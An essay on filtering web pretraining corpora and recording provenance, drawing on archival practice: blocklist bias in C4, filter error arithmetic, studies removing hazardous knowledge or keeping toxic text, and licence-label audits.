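Google researchers built C4, an early public web corpus, from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. They filtered it with a blocklist, dropping every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. A blocklist ignores context, so "sex" counts against a school biology page as much as against a pornographic one.

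Heuristics are rule-based tests of form, like those in Dolma 3. C4's rules deleted any line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a full stop or similar mark. They also deleted pages that had fewer than five sentences or that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. Rules like these favour continuous prose. They would strip the ingredients from a recipe but keep the instructions, and they would delete many poems.

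Quality classifiers, such as the one used for Dolma 3, score a page by how closely it resembles chosen examples, often Wikipedia articles. Treating that resemblance as quality is the builder's judgement. A simple classifier learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, then adds up the weights of those that appear on a new page.

Toxicity classifiers learn from texts that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. Training them this way assumes that abuse shows in the words alone, regardless of who is speaking, and that everyone would agree on which passages are abusive. Desai and colleagues cite research against both assumptions. A court report that quotes a slur can get a score similar to an insult's, and so can a group's friendly use of a word that outsiders use against it.

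Filters usually find personal details by pattern matching. A pattern describes the shape of a detail, such as some characters, an @ sign and a domain name for an email address. It will catch a museum's public enquiries address but miss a post about a named neighbour's cancer treatment. The pattern for an IP address, four numbers separated by dots, also matches some software version numbers. Desai and colleagues object that this method treats privacy as a property of separate strings, when it depends on context. The practice is still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, lists scrubbing of sensitive personal details across all the pretraining data. The developers also removed duplicates to reduce memorisation, since models are more likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data.

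Filters for dangerous technical knowledge need examples from experts. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) started with 15,231 research papers that specialists had chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for knowledge about biological weapons. They used a language model to extract scientific terms from each paper, then discarded those too common in general biology, which left 6,178. Their blocklist flags any page with at least two of these terms. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a birth defect, so a good deal of ordinary medical text is at risk of being flagged. The team therefore trained a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents to recheck the flagged pages.

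*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely a page mentions names on a list. Another used a model trained on dangerous text and flagged any page that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The two most accurate methods used written rules about what counts as harmful, and so most resemble an archivist working from a collecting policy.

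### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a corpus has one billion documents and 0.1% of them, or one million, contain something sensitive. A filter with 95% recall catches 950,000 of the sensitive documents and misses 50,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly removes 1% of the 999 million harmless documents, or about 10 million. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are sensitive, is therefore 950,000 / (950,000 + 9,990,000), or about 9%, even though it classifies about 99% of all documents correctly.

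If p is the share of sensitive documents, r the filter's recall and f its false-positive rate, then precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, precision depends mostly on f. A builder can change r and f together by moving the threshold, the score above which the filter removes a document. The figures below are invented, but the trade-off they show is typical.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Sensitive documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
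|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 million | 2% |
| Original threshold | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| High threshold | 80% | 0.1% | 200,000 | 1 million | 44% |
| Original threshold, then a second filter | 90% | 0.05% | 97,500 | 0.5 million | 64% |

The second filter in the last row looks only at the 10.9 million documents that the first one flagged. It confirms 95% of the sensitive ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a page that one misclassifies may well be misclassified by the other. A second stage can clear harmless documents, but it cannot find anything that the first stage missed, so builders should set the first stage to miss as little as possible. O'Brien and colleagues did this with a blocklist that caught 98% of the relevant documents in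 their tests, with a precision of only 44% to 58%. This also saves compute, because the slower classifier processes only the 8.4% of pages that the blocklist flags.

Even the 44% figure probably makes the blocklist look better than it is, because over a third of the test documents were on the target subject and far fewer web pages are. When O'Brien and colleagues ran the classifier on the flagged pretraining pages at an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it classified 0.94% of the corpus as on the target subject. If those classifications were roughly right, only about one in nine of the flagged pages was on the subject.

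Precision also varies by source. On a site where 10% of pages are sensitive, the filter in the example would have a precision of 91%. This is another reason to judge whole sites first, since a curator who knows which sites are likely to hold sensitive pages can apply a stricter filter only to those sites.

One person would need about 91 years of full-time work to read everything the example filter flags, at a minute a page. Reading a random 1,000 of the flagged documents takes about two days and estimates the filter's precision to within two percentage points. Recall is much harder to check because only about one in 20,000 of the documents the filter keeps is one it should have flagged, so a reader would need about 330 hours to find a single example. Builders therefore measure recall on test documents with known labels, and the result is reliable only to the extent that those documents resemble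 the corpus.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some with a language model. The most accurate detector on these was a large model that followed written instructions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model they had trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second stage after the small one. The language model they then trained on the filtered corpus did slightly better on questions about weapons, the opposite of what they wanted. They suspect real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents.

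### What C4's blocklist removed

An overall error rate is an average, and the errors can fall much more heavily on some writers than on others. Dodge and colleagues showed this by comparing C4 with a version made with every filter except the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the text. The removed pages were on average three times as long as the rest, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

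The team then sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The team also estimated each document's dialect, using a model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets can only roughly estimate the dialect of web pages, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

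Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were also more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. The list was right more often than wrong in that small sample, but it also removed pages about same-sex marriage.

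There is less evidence that the blocklist let harmful text through than that it removed text at unequal rates. Dodge and colleagues argue that it must have let some through, because people can express hatred through innuendo without using a listed word, but they did not measure how much hateful text C4 contained. Desai and colleagues later cited the audit as finding the blocklist ineffective at removing harmful language, which the audit did not establish. The unequal removal rates were enough for Dodge and colleagues to recommend against blocklists.

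Quality classifiers are also biased against writers from poorer, rural and less educated areas, and their bias is harder to see than a blocklist's. A reader can identify the word that excluded a page from C4, but a classifier trained on Wikipedia produces only a score. Nobody can calculate the classifier's precision without an independent judgement of which pages are good, because its only definition of quality is resemblance to its training examples. The practical way to check for bias is to read pages near the cut-off, as the GPT-NL team does, and see who wrote them.

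### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Until 2025, few researchers had published tests of whether removing a subject from pretraining data stops a model from learning it. Such a test requires training at least two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus.

O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, topping up the filtered corpora to reach that total. For the final 50 billion tokens they switched to a mix with more science and more questions and answers, and filtered that too. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology with possible weapons uses. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without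 being shown the others.

Chen and colleagues did not publish the sizes of the paired models they used. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used smaller models and tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology.

| Experiment | Model size | Text removed | Targeted ability | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
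| O'Brien and colleagues, blocklist only | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.4% of documents, 9.4% in the final mix | 43.0% to 35.4% on multiple choice; 36.3% to 24.4% on the harder version (chance is 25%) | Average of four general tests from 56.1% to 55.5% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, blocklist then classifier | 6.9 billion parameters | About 5% of documents in the final mix | 43.0% to 35.3%; 36.3% to 25.7% | Average from 56.1% to 57.4% |
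| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", not published | Not published | 33.7% to 30.8% (chance is 25%) | No significant drop |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters | 3% to 50% of tokens in tests of the threshold | Near chance on two medical exams | Biology slightly worse, other subjects unchanged |

All three teams reduced the ability they targeted with little loss of other abilities. The reduction in the Anthropic experiment was modest. Chen and colleagues report that the model lost 33% of its advantage over guessing. They tried a range of thresholds and chose one that caused no significant loss on other tests. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, adding the classifier barely reduced protection and slightly improved general scores. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, but that figure leaves out the expert examples,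 which came from a dataset that cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford's main contribution was to filter single tokens. A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page, even if only part of an otherwise harmless article is about medicine. Their filter keeps the page and excludes the medical tokens from training, either by ignoring the model's errors on them or by also replacing them with a blank marker. Archivists do something similar when they redact a few lines so that they can release a file. At every threshold tested, token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering, with less damage to the model's ability in biology. When they replaced medical tokens in training their largest model, an ordinary model could do as well on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, an ordinary model needed about 1/30.

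They also tested what happens when the filter makes mistakes. Labelling text at random, even a small part of the time, made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text largely made up for a poor classifier, provided the model was large enough to learn the other subjects from what remained. It also made performance somewhat worse in all areas.

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. Developers usually make a model safer after pretraining, but attackers can often undo that work with a few hundred steps of extra training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers. However, they could still use information that an attacker supplied. When given a paper's abstract, a filtered model answered questions about it well. One of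 the safety methods applied after pretraining blocked this, but no combination of defences held up against an attacker who used both extra training and supplied text. Kyle O'Brien, who led the work, has since warned on the forum LessWrong that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution when it is not.

The largest model of known size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they caution that a much larger model might learn a dangerous subject from the few pages a filter misses. If so, the 50,000 documents that the example filter missed would matter more for larger models.

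### Whether to remove toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found a reason to keep some hateful text in a pretraining corpus, even though it seems natural to remove as much as possible, as with weapons research. They trained models of one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five points. Then they applied several methods of making a finished model less toxic, and scored its output from 0 to 100 with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier.

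| Correction after pretraining | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Further training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Further training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes to push it away from toxic output. The model trained on some 4chan data was more toxic than the C4 model at first, but less toxic after every correction. Strong steering made its ordinary writing noticeably worse, but weak steering did very little damage and still left it less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering. The benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

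Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal activity. If vᵢ is the unit vector for concept i, its entanglement is the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j. This is 0 when the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some overlap is unavoidable. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 concepts, the rarest concepts in the training data overlapped most with others, and the overlap fell as they became more common. If toxicity works the same way, pushing a model away from it will disturb fewer unrelated abilities when the model was trained on enough toxic text. Consistent with this, simple classifiers could detect toxicity slightly better from the internal activity of the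 model trained with 25% 4chan data.

The experiment used only small models, and 4chan differs from C4 in much more than abuse. The blocklist had already removed text from C4, so the experiment compared an unusually clean corpus with one that had a high concentration of toxic text. A typical web corpus lies between the two.

This result seems to conflict with the success of filtering out biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in only a small part of the corpus, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of it. Rathi and Radford found that, when taught to refuse medical questions, a model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing more harmless requests. They think it only had to detect that the words were unfamiliar. Toxic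 sentences mostly use familiar words, so a model that has seen little abuse has fewer cues for recognizing it. However, a model trained with whole medical documents removed refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones.

Together these findings support strict filters for narrow technical subjects and lighter ones for offensive language. But a corpus builder who publishes the data cannot know whether users will correct their models afterwards, and uncorrected models trained on more 4chan data produced more toxic output. Labelling abusive pages and letting users decide whether to remove them would serve both those who correct their models and those who don't.

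*Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a language model rewrote unsafe pages as explanations of why the content was dangerous or misleading. This produced over 100 billion tokens. When O'Brien and colleagues later tested models from this project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist extra training better than unfiltered ones. Archivists prefer to leave the original words of offensive records in place and add notes, sometimes with advice from the people the records insult. Corpus builders have less reason to protect the wording, but they should keep the original page because nobody can recover it from the rewritten one.

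### Checking and reversing a filter's decisions

Archivists would ask whether an appraisal's criteria are in writing, whether someone has reviewed what staff rejected, and whether mistakes can be corrected. Dataset builders do best on the written criteria. C4's word list and the code for *Deep Ignorance* are public. Commercial developers disclose much less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* names the kinds of content that were filtered, but gives no thresholds or amounts. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful data, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Even a published rule may lack a justification. C4's word list was made for search suggestions, so citing it doesn't explain why a language model shouldn't be trained on the pages it excludes.

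Few builders report reading the documents they rejected. Chen and colleagues did, and found that the flagged samples matched the dangerous content they were looking for. This tested the filter's precision, but not how much dangerous content it missed. Outsiders audited C4 after other teams had already trained large models on it. One person could have read 1,000 of the pages C4's filter rejected in about two days and found that most were not about sex.

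Correcting a filtering mistake requires keeping the rejected text, or at least the exact filter and the original crawl. Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the blocklist, so anyone who disagrees with the list can ignore it. The version without the blocklist is 75 gigabytes larger. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their rejected text because a collection of pages selected for dangerous knowledge is itself a hazard, but others could reconstruct much of it from their public starting corpus and code. A model that has already finished training can only be corrected by training it further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford found that this takes fairly little compute for a developer but still a lot for an attacker.

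Archivists have been slower to hand decisions over to software. *AI in Archival Science* (Shinde, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 papers on AI in archives and records management. The techniques it lists mostly recognise names, read handwriting, classify images and retrieve documents, which helps staff use records more than decide what to keep. Software does help archivists make judgements about email, because they must screen large mailboxes for confidential messages before giving researchers access. The program ePADD finds the names in a mailbox and makes it searchable, so archivists can go straight to the messages most likely to be confidential.

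The 81 participants in the 2022 webinar came from countries including Brazil, Cameroon and France. Bayeck and colleagues conclude from the discussions that human judgement will remain critical. They consider the review of sensitive records especially hard to automate, because it depends on who said something, to whom and why. They declined to write general guidelines because they thought institutions differ too much, but they called for agreed measures of success. These opinions come from about four hours of discussion and were not tested in a trial. Archives could learn about measurement from corpus builders, who have tested filters by training models on filtered and unfiltered data.

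Corpus builders could copy the archivists' division of labour for doubtful cases. An archivist can read every message that the software flags in one person's mailbox, but reading 10.9 million web pages is impossible. A team could instead divide its sources into ten groups by language, dialect or kind of site, and read 1,000 rejected pages from each, which would take one person about 170 hours, or roughly a month. If one group lost far more harmless pages than the rest, the team could raise the threshold for that group and restore the pages before training.

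## Recording where the material came from

A corpus team has to know where a page came from to restore it if a filter wrongly rejected it, or to remove it if the filter wrongly kept it. Archivists have thought about where material comes from since the nineteenth century, and they record much more than an address.

### Provenance in an archive

French and Dutch archivists developed the principle of provenance in the nineteenth century, and government archives in Britain and the United States adopted it early in the twentieth. Its two main rules are respect for the fonds, which means keeping one creator's records together, and respect for original order, which means keeping them in the creator's own order.

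The rules matter because people use records to interpret other records. A note that reads "Agreed, go ahead" is useless to a historian on its own. If the note sits in a ministry's folder directly behind a proposal to close a hospital, it shows who approved the closure. The folder is also evidence that the note is genuine, since a forger would have had to get into the ministry's files. That argument works only if archivists can name everyone who has held the folder since, so they also record an unbroken history of custody.

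Art dealers and software engineers also use the word provenance, but they mean the history of a single object, such as one painting's owners or one file's edits. A corpus that stores an address for every page records provenance in the engineers' sense. The address identifies the page but doesn't explain its purpose on the site.

Archivists have since widened the meaning of provenance. The Canadian archivist Tom Nesmith wrote about a journal that the fur trader Johann Steinbruck kept on birchbark in 1802 and 1803. Under the older rules, its provenance is Steinbruck or his employer, the North West Company. Nesmith's broader concept, societal provenance, also includes the Aboriginal communities whose practice of writing on birchbark Steinbruck had adopted, his marriage to an Aboriginal woman, the family that kept the journal, and the editors and translators who helped turn it into a coffee-table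 book in 1999. Verne Harris, writing about the South African government's archives under apartheid, stressed what never reached them. Officials destroyed some records, archivists selected among the rest, and researchers see only what Harris called "a sliver of a sliver of a sliver".

A forum post similarly depends on its writer, the members the writer was answering, the moderators who deleted other replies, the company that decided who could join, and the crawler that fetched some threads and not others.

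### What each processing step destroys

Common Crawl stores its captures in WARC files, a standard format for web archives that keeps a page's code together with its address, the time of capture and the server's response. A corpus builder therefore starts with most of what an engineer would call provenance, but later steps in the pipeline discard much of it.

| Step | What disappears |
|---|---|
| Crawling | Neighbouring pages that the crawler did not fetch, and the ends of very long files |
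| Text extraction | Links, images and layout, often the date and the author's name, and notices in the page footer |
| Rules for lines and sentences | Headings, signatures and copyright lines |
| Removal of duplicates | The addresses and dates of the other copies |
| Removal of repeated passages | Terms that a site prints on every page |
| Sorting by topic and quality | The connection between pages of the same site |

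Licence notices are especially likely to be lost because three of these steps can delete them. A Creative Commons licence often appears as a small link at the foot of the page, which text extraction tends to discard as clutter. If the text survives extraction, a rule like C4's, which drops lines that don't end in punctuation, will remove most copyright lines. Dolma 3's removal of repeated passages could then cut a long notice from every page but one. A team that wants to know a page's licence has to look for it before extraction and store it separately.

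Separating a page from its neighbouring pages does the most damage to its meaning. A satirical news site may be identified as satire only on its "about" page, so its articles look like ordinary reporting once a pipeline mixes them with millions of other news pages. Medical advice from 2009 is misleading in a similar way without its date.

Much of this loss is avoidable. Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026), in *RefinedGAW*, built a corpus from 26 crawls of German university websites made between 2012 and 2025. They extracted text from 785.8 million captured web pages and found only 111.3 million distinct texts. To avoid storing duplicates, they stored each text only once, but they recorded the crawls, addresses and capture times of all its copies, with links to other versions that had appeared at the same address. A historian could use those links to follow how a department rewrote its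 home page.

### One letter at three addresses

Suppose that in 1961 someone wrote to a brother about their sister's stay in a psychiatric hospital. The family later gave the letter to a regional archive, which put a transcript online under terms that let readers use it for private research but not republish it. One reader posted it to a family-history forum anyway. A site that republishes other people's pages to earn money from advertising also copied it. Common Crawl captured the archive's page in 2019, the copying site's in 2021 and the forum's in 2023.

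Given three nearly identical texts, a deduplication program keeps one. Dolma 3's rule for near-copies favours the latest crawl, so the forum copy survives. For identical texts, *CORTEX* keeps the copy that comes first in the alphabetical order of its files. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a widely used web corpus, reports an experiment that removed all but one randomly chosen occurrence of every duplicated line. An archivist would ask which copy is closest to the original and who had the right to publish it, but none of these rules takes either into account.

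In 2026 the sister's children ask the archive to close the letter. The archive takes the page down and changes its robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. When a site opts out this way, the corpus team deletes every document with an address on that site. The team finds none from the archive, because deduplication removed the archive's copy long ago, so the letter stays in the corpus under the forum's address.

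Real projects apply opt-outs in this way. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), a paper on a multilingual model, describes dropping web pages from sites that had no robots.txt, or whose robots.txt blocked Common Crawl's crawler in July 2024. This rule is stricter than most but would still miss the letter because it tests only the surviving address. How far such signals express consent is a separate question about access.

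If the team had kept the addresses of the discarded copies, a search for the archive's address would have led to the forum copy. The program shouldn't delete that copy automatically, because a site that copies encyclopedia articles could also opt out, and an automatic rule would then remove the encyclopedia's own articles. Capture dates don't reliably show which version came first, since crawlers visit some sites more often than others and may reach a copy before the original. A person has to decide, and in this case the archive's terms of use and the subject of the letter would make the decision easy.

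The list also covers only the copies that the program recognised. If the letter breaks into 400 fragments and the comments on the forum page add 100 more, the Jaccard index of the two pages is 400/500, or 0.8, a common threshold for a match. With 400 fragments of comments, it falls to 0.5. The program then keeps both pages as separate documents and records no link between them. Finding that forum page would require searching for passages of the letter.

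### A provenance record and what it costs

The table below lists the fields of a record that would have caught the simpler case, with a rough size for each. The sizes assume an average address of 100 characters and three discarded copies for every document kept, which is close to the ratio in Dolma 3.

| Field | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A 128-bit fingerprint of the final text | 16 |
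| Address | The full web address of the kept copy | 100 |
| Crawl date | Time of capture, to the second | 4 |
| Archive file and offset | Which crawl file holds the page, where in the file it starts, and its length | 12 |
| Licence and opt-out signals | Codes for what the page and site stated at the time, and a pointer to the saved robots.txt | 12 |
| Transformations | Version of the pipeline, filter scores, positions of passages cut | 24 |
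| Discarded duplicates | Address, date and archive position of each copy | 348 |
| Who decided | Number of the written decision that admitted the site | 4 |
| **Total** | | **520** |

These records take 520 gigabytes per billion documents before compression. At $25 per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, one copy costs about $13 a month. Records for the 9.7 billion web pages in Dolma 3's cleaned pool would take about five terabytes, roughly 15% of the space of the text, and cost about $1,500 a year. With six discarded copies per text, as in RefinedGAW, each record would grow from 520 to about 870 bytes. The team could also log an archive position and a one-byte code for the removal rule for each of the 214 billion pages that Dolma 3's first filters rejected, which would take under three terabytes.

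The address is the most familiar field but the least durable. On 3 August 2026, Idahl and colleagues tried to fetch a sample of 20,000 of their documents from the live web. They estimate that 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs are still available. Availability was 19% for web pages captured in February 2013 and 75% for those from June 2025. Only 5% of the web pages returned exactly the archived text. The archive file and offset point to the bytes that the crawler received, so they work for as long as Common Crawl keeps its files.

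Licence and opt-out signals need to be saved when a page is captured because nobody can reconstruct them later. The crawler behind RefinedGAW obeyed robots.txt, but for most of the years it ran, websites had no machine-readable way to refuse text and data mining specifically. Idahl and colleagues therefore cannot filter their older captures by what the owners wanted at the time, and their download tool applies each site's current rules instead.

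To record how it transformed the material, a team that extracts text with a model that reads page images has to keep the output and its fingerprint as well as name the software. More than half of the PDFs that Idahl and colleagues could still download were identical to the archived files, but only 36% of those produced the same text again, because the model they used does not always give the same output.

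For the last field, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes logging who approved the start of a large training run and any exception made for a particular source. One decision usually covers a whole site, so each document needs only a pointer to that decision.

Storage is therefore a poor excuse for having no records. Engineers must carry the identifier through every step, which is tedious to add to an old pipeline but fairly easy in a new one. Legal exposure probably discourages developers more. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the decline in disclosure to both the scale of collection and growing copyright scrutiny. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), courts consider separately whether training is a permitted use and whether the developer lawfully acquired its copy, and have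 been less sympathetic to developers on acquisition. A good provenance record helps a developer who crawled public pages but incriminates one who downloaded a shadow library. If records remain voluntary, the developers whose sources are most legally doubtful will have the strongest reason not to keep them.

### How reliable licence records are

A licence field is useful only if it is accurate. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has checked licence labels by hand in two large audits. Mahari and colleagues began with 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. They looked for the licence that each dataset's authors had chosen, then compared it with the label on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where developers find data.

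| Site | No licence listed | Label matched the audit | Label too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The team cut the share with no known licence to 30% by searching papers, code repositories and project pages. Much of the confusion came from people assuming that the licence on a project's code also covered its data. The "too permissive" column somewhat overstates the problem, because it counts a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one. But clearly dangerous mistakes were also common. Of the 432 datasets whose authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face listed 122, or 28%, as open to commercial use.

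Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, extended the audit to 3,916 datasets and traced each one back to its sources. Non-commercial licences covered 25% of the text datasets, 33% of the speech datasets and 32% of the video datasets. But the original sources' terms placed non-commercial restrictions on 99.8% of the text, 78% of the speech and 99% of the video. These terms had been lost when the data was repackaged. The 99.8% probably overstates how much text is restricted, since one restricted source seems to be enough to count a whole dataset. The paper also leaves open whether such terms are enforceable.

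Neither figure transfers directly to pretraining. The text datasets in both audits are for fine-tuning, a later stage, and many of the restrictions come from OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competitors. A crawl of human writing has less of that problem but a worse one in its place, because most web pages have no explicit licence and a corpus licence can easily hide this. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) gives the example of Dolma, which many people believe to be openly licensed. The Allen Institute's licence covers the arrangement of the dataset, but the pages belong to their writers. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports the same confusion over CommonPool, a huge set of image addresses with captions. The licence permits commercial use of the table of addresses but does not extend to the images.

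Even an accurate label may be lost when material is reused. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced datasets into models and then into applications. They examined 1,015 datasets with permissive software licences such as MIT, which let anyone reuse a work provided they pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Of these datasets, 96.5% lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3% had both the text and the notice. Of the models trained on datasets with both, 28% kept the notice, as did 6% of the applications using models with both.

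Jewitt and colleagues argue that a license label without the license text may leave users with no valid permission. That seems too severe, since an owner who writes "MIT" on a dataset has made the intention fairly clear. Their figures on what happens when data is passed on are more worrying, because each handover is a step in the chain of custody and recipients usually break it.

### Provenance that software can read

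Auditors spent so long tracing licences because the information was in papers, web pages and free-text notes. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 record this information in standard forms that programs can check. Most build on PROV, a model from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body. PROV describes an item's history in terms of entities (such as a file), activities (such as a filtering step) and agents (the person or program responsible). These categories closely match the archivist's questions about what a thing is, what happened to it and who did it.

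*SetGo* (2026), a tool for scientific datasets, records a dataset's history with a fingerprint for every file, checks the licence against a standard registry and copies its conditions into public catalogue entries. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) describes storing the origin of images inside the dataset, which makes it harder to lose. Such methods are not yet widely adopted. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that the vast majority of widely used machine-learning frameworks still produce provenance in proprietary formats, which makes it hard to share data or combine tools.

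*Compliance Rating Scheme* (Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri, 2025) proposes a grade that a developer could read at a glance. A dataset starts at G and rises one letter for each criterion it meets, reaching A if it meets all six.

1. Its makers publish their code, or describe sourcing and filtering in enough detail for others to repeat them.
2. It uses every item within the licence in that item's own metadata.
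3. It flags items whose metadata is inconclusive.
4. Authors who have not consented can ask for their items to come out.
5. A dated log lists every change and the items affected.
6. Each item's metadata names the dataset and states how long the makers will keep it.

DatasetSentinel, a free software library, calculates the grade. It reads metadata in the C2PA format, a standard that attaches a cryptographically verifiable history to an image, video or sound file. For some dataset-wide criteria, it may use a language model to read the dataset's web page, and the user can correct the answers. Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri tried the scheme on four datasets.

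| Dataset | Contents | Criteria failed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDOM People | AI-generated videos based on consenting people | 6 | B |
| SOD4SB | 39,070 bird photographs taken by the makers | 5 and 6 | C |
| MS COCO | Over 300,000 photographs from Flickr | 2 to 6 | F |
| TikTok Dataset | 300 dance videos from TikTok | All | G |

The ranking is sensible, but the equal weights are not. A dataset earns as much credit for keeping a perfect log of changes as for respecting its contributors' licences. The item-level tests also require every item to pass, which almost no web-scale collection could achieve. An open text corpus with published code and a way to request removals, but no metadata for individual pages, would get an E, however carefully its makers chose the sources. The scheme was built for images, video and audio, and Bohacek and Vilanova Echavarri acknowledge that most media online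 still lack the metadata that the library reads.

They also asked a small group of AI practitioners to try the library. Average scores for ease of use and likely adoption ranged from 5.3 to 5.9 out of 7. One participant explained a lower answer by writing that "my projects aren't really about ethics". A grade will have little effect on such users unless dataset platforms display it.

### Maemura's and Caswell's objections

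Emily Maemura, who studies archived web data at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thinks AI researchers define provenance too narrowly. Maemura's main example is *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), in which members of the Data Provenance Initiative call for a provenance standard. On Maemura's reading, they treat authenticity as proof that nobody has tampered with a file, treat creators as copyright holders whose permission developers need, and barely mention the people who label data. Maemura thinks this reduces provenance to identifying one rights holder, mostly because rights holders can sue.

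The paper does emphasise the law, arguing that a standard would reduce legal risk and help enforce copyright, but the Initiative's audits go beyond legal questions. Longpre and colleagues recorded where the makers of datasets are based, and found that organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of the content, while those in North America and Europe account for 93% of the text. These figures describe only the institutions that assembled the data, however, and Maemura is right that the people who wrote the text or appear in it are still missing from the record.

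One lesson Maemura draws from archives is that authenticity and evidence are always partial and political, because both social conditions and technical choices decide what survives. A provenance record can expose the technical choices. A log of rejected pages shows what each filter removed, and saved opt-out signals distinguish sites that refused crawling from sites the crawler never found. That distinction matters because, as web archive researchers have pointed out, missing material may reflect someone's deliberate choice and not a gap to fill. Some material is missing before filtering begins. By an estimate that Idahl and colleagues cite, a single crawl of the German academic web reaches only about half of the pages it could, and no log can list writing that nobody put online.

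Another lesson is to consider everyone with a relationship to the record, not only those with legal rights to it. Maemura draws on the archival scholars Michelle Caswell and Marika Cifor, who hold that archivists have responsibilities to a record's creator, the people it describes, its users and the wider community. In the example of the 1961 letter, the writer's heirs would normally own the copyright, but the sister, who owns nothing, has the most to lose. A curator could use the provenance record to find the archive, whose staff may know who she was, but none of the record's eight fields mentions her. Nobody could fill in a field for the people described in 9.7 billion pages, but a curator could write a note for a whole site, such as "members discuss relatives' illnesses", and attach it to the decision to admit the site.

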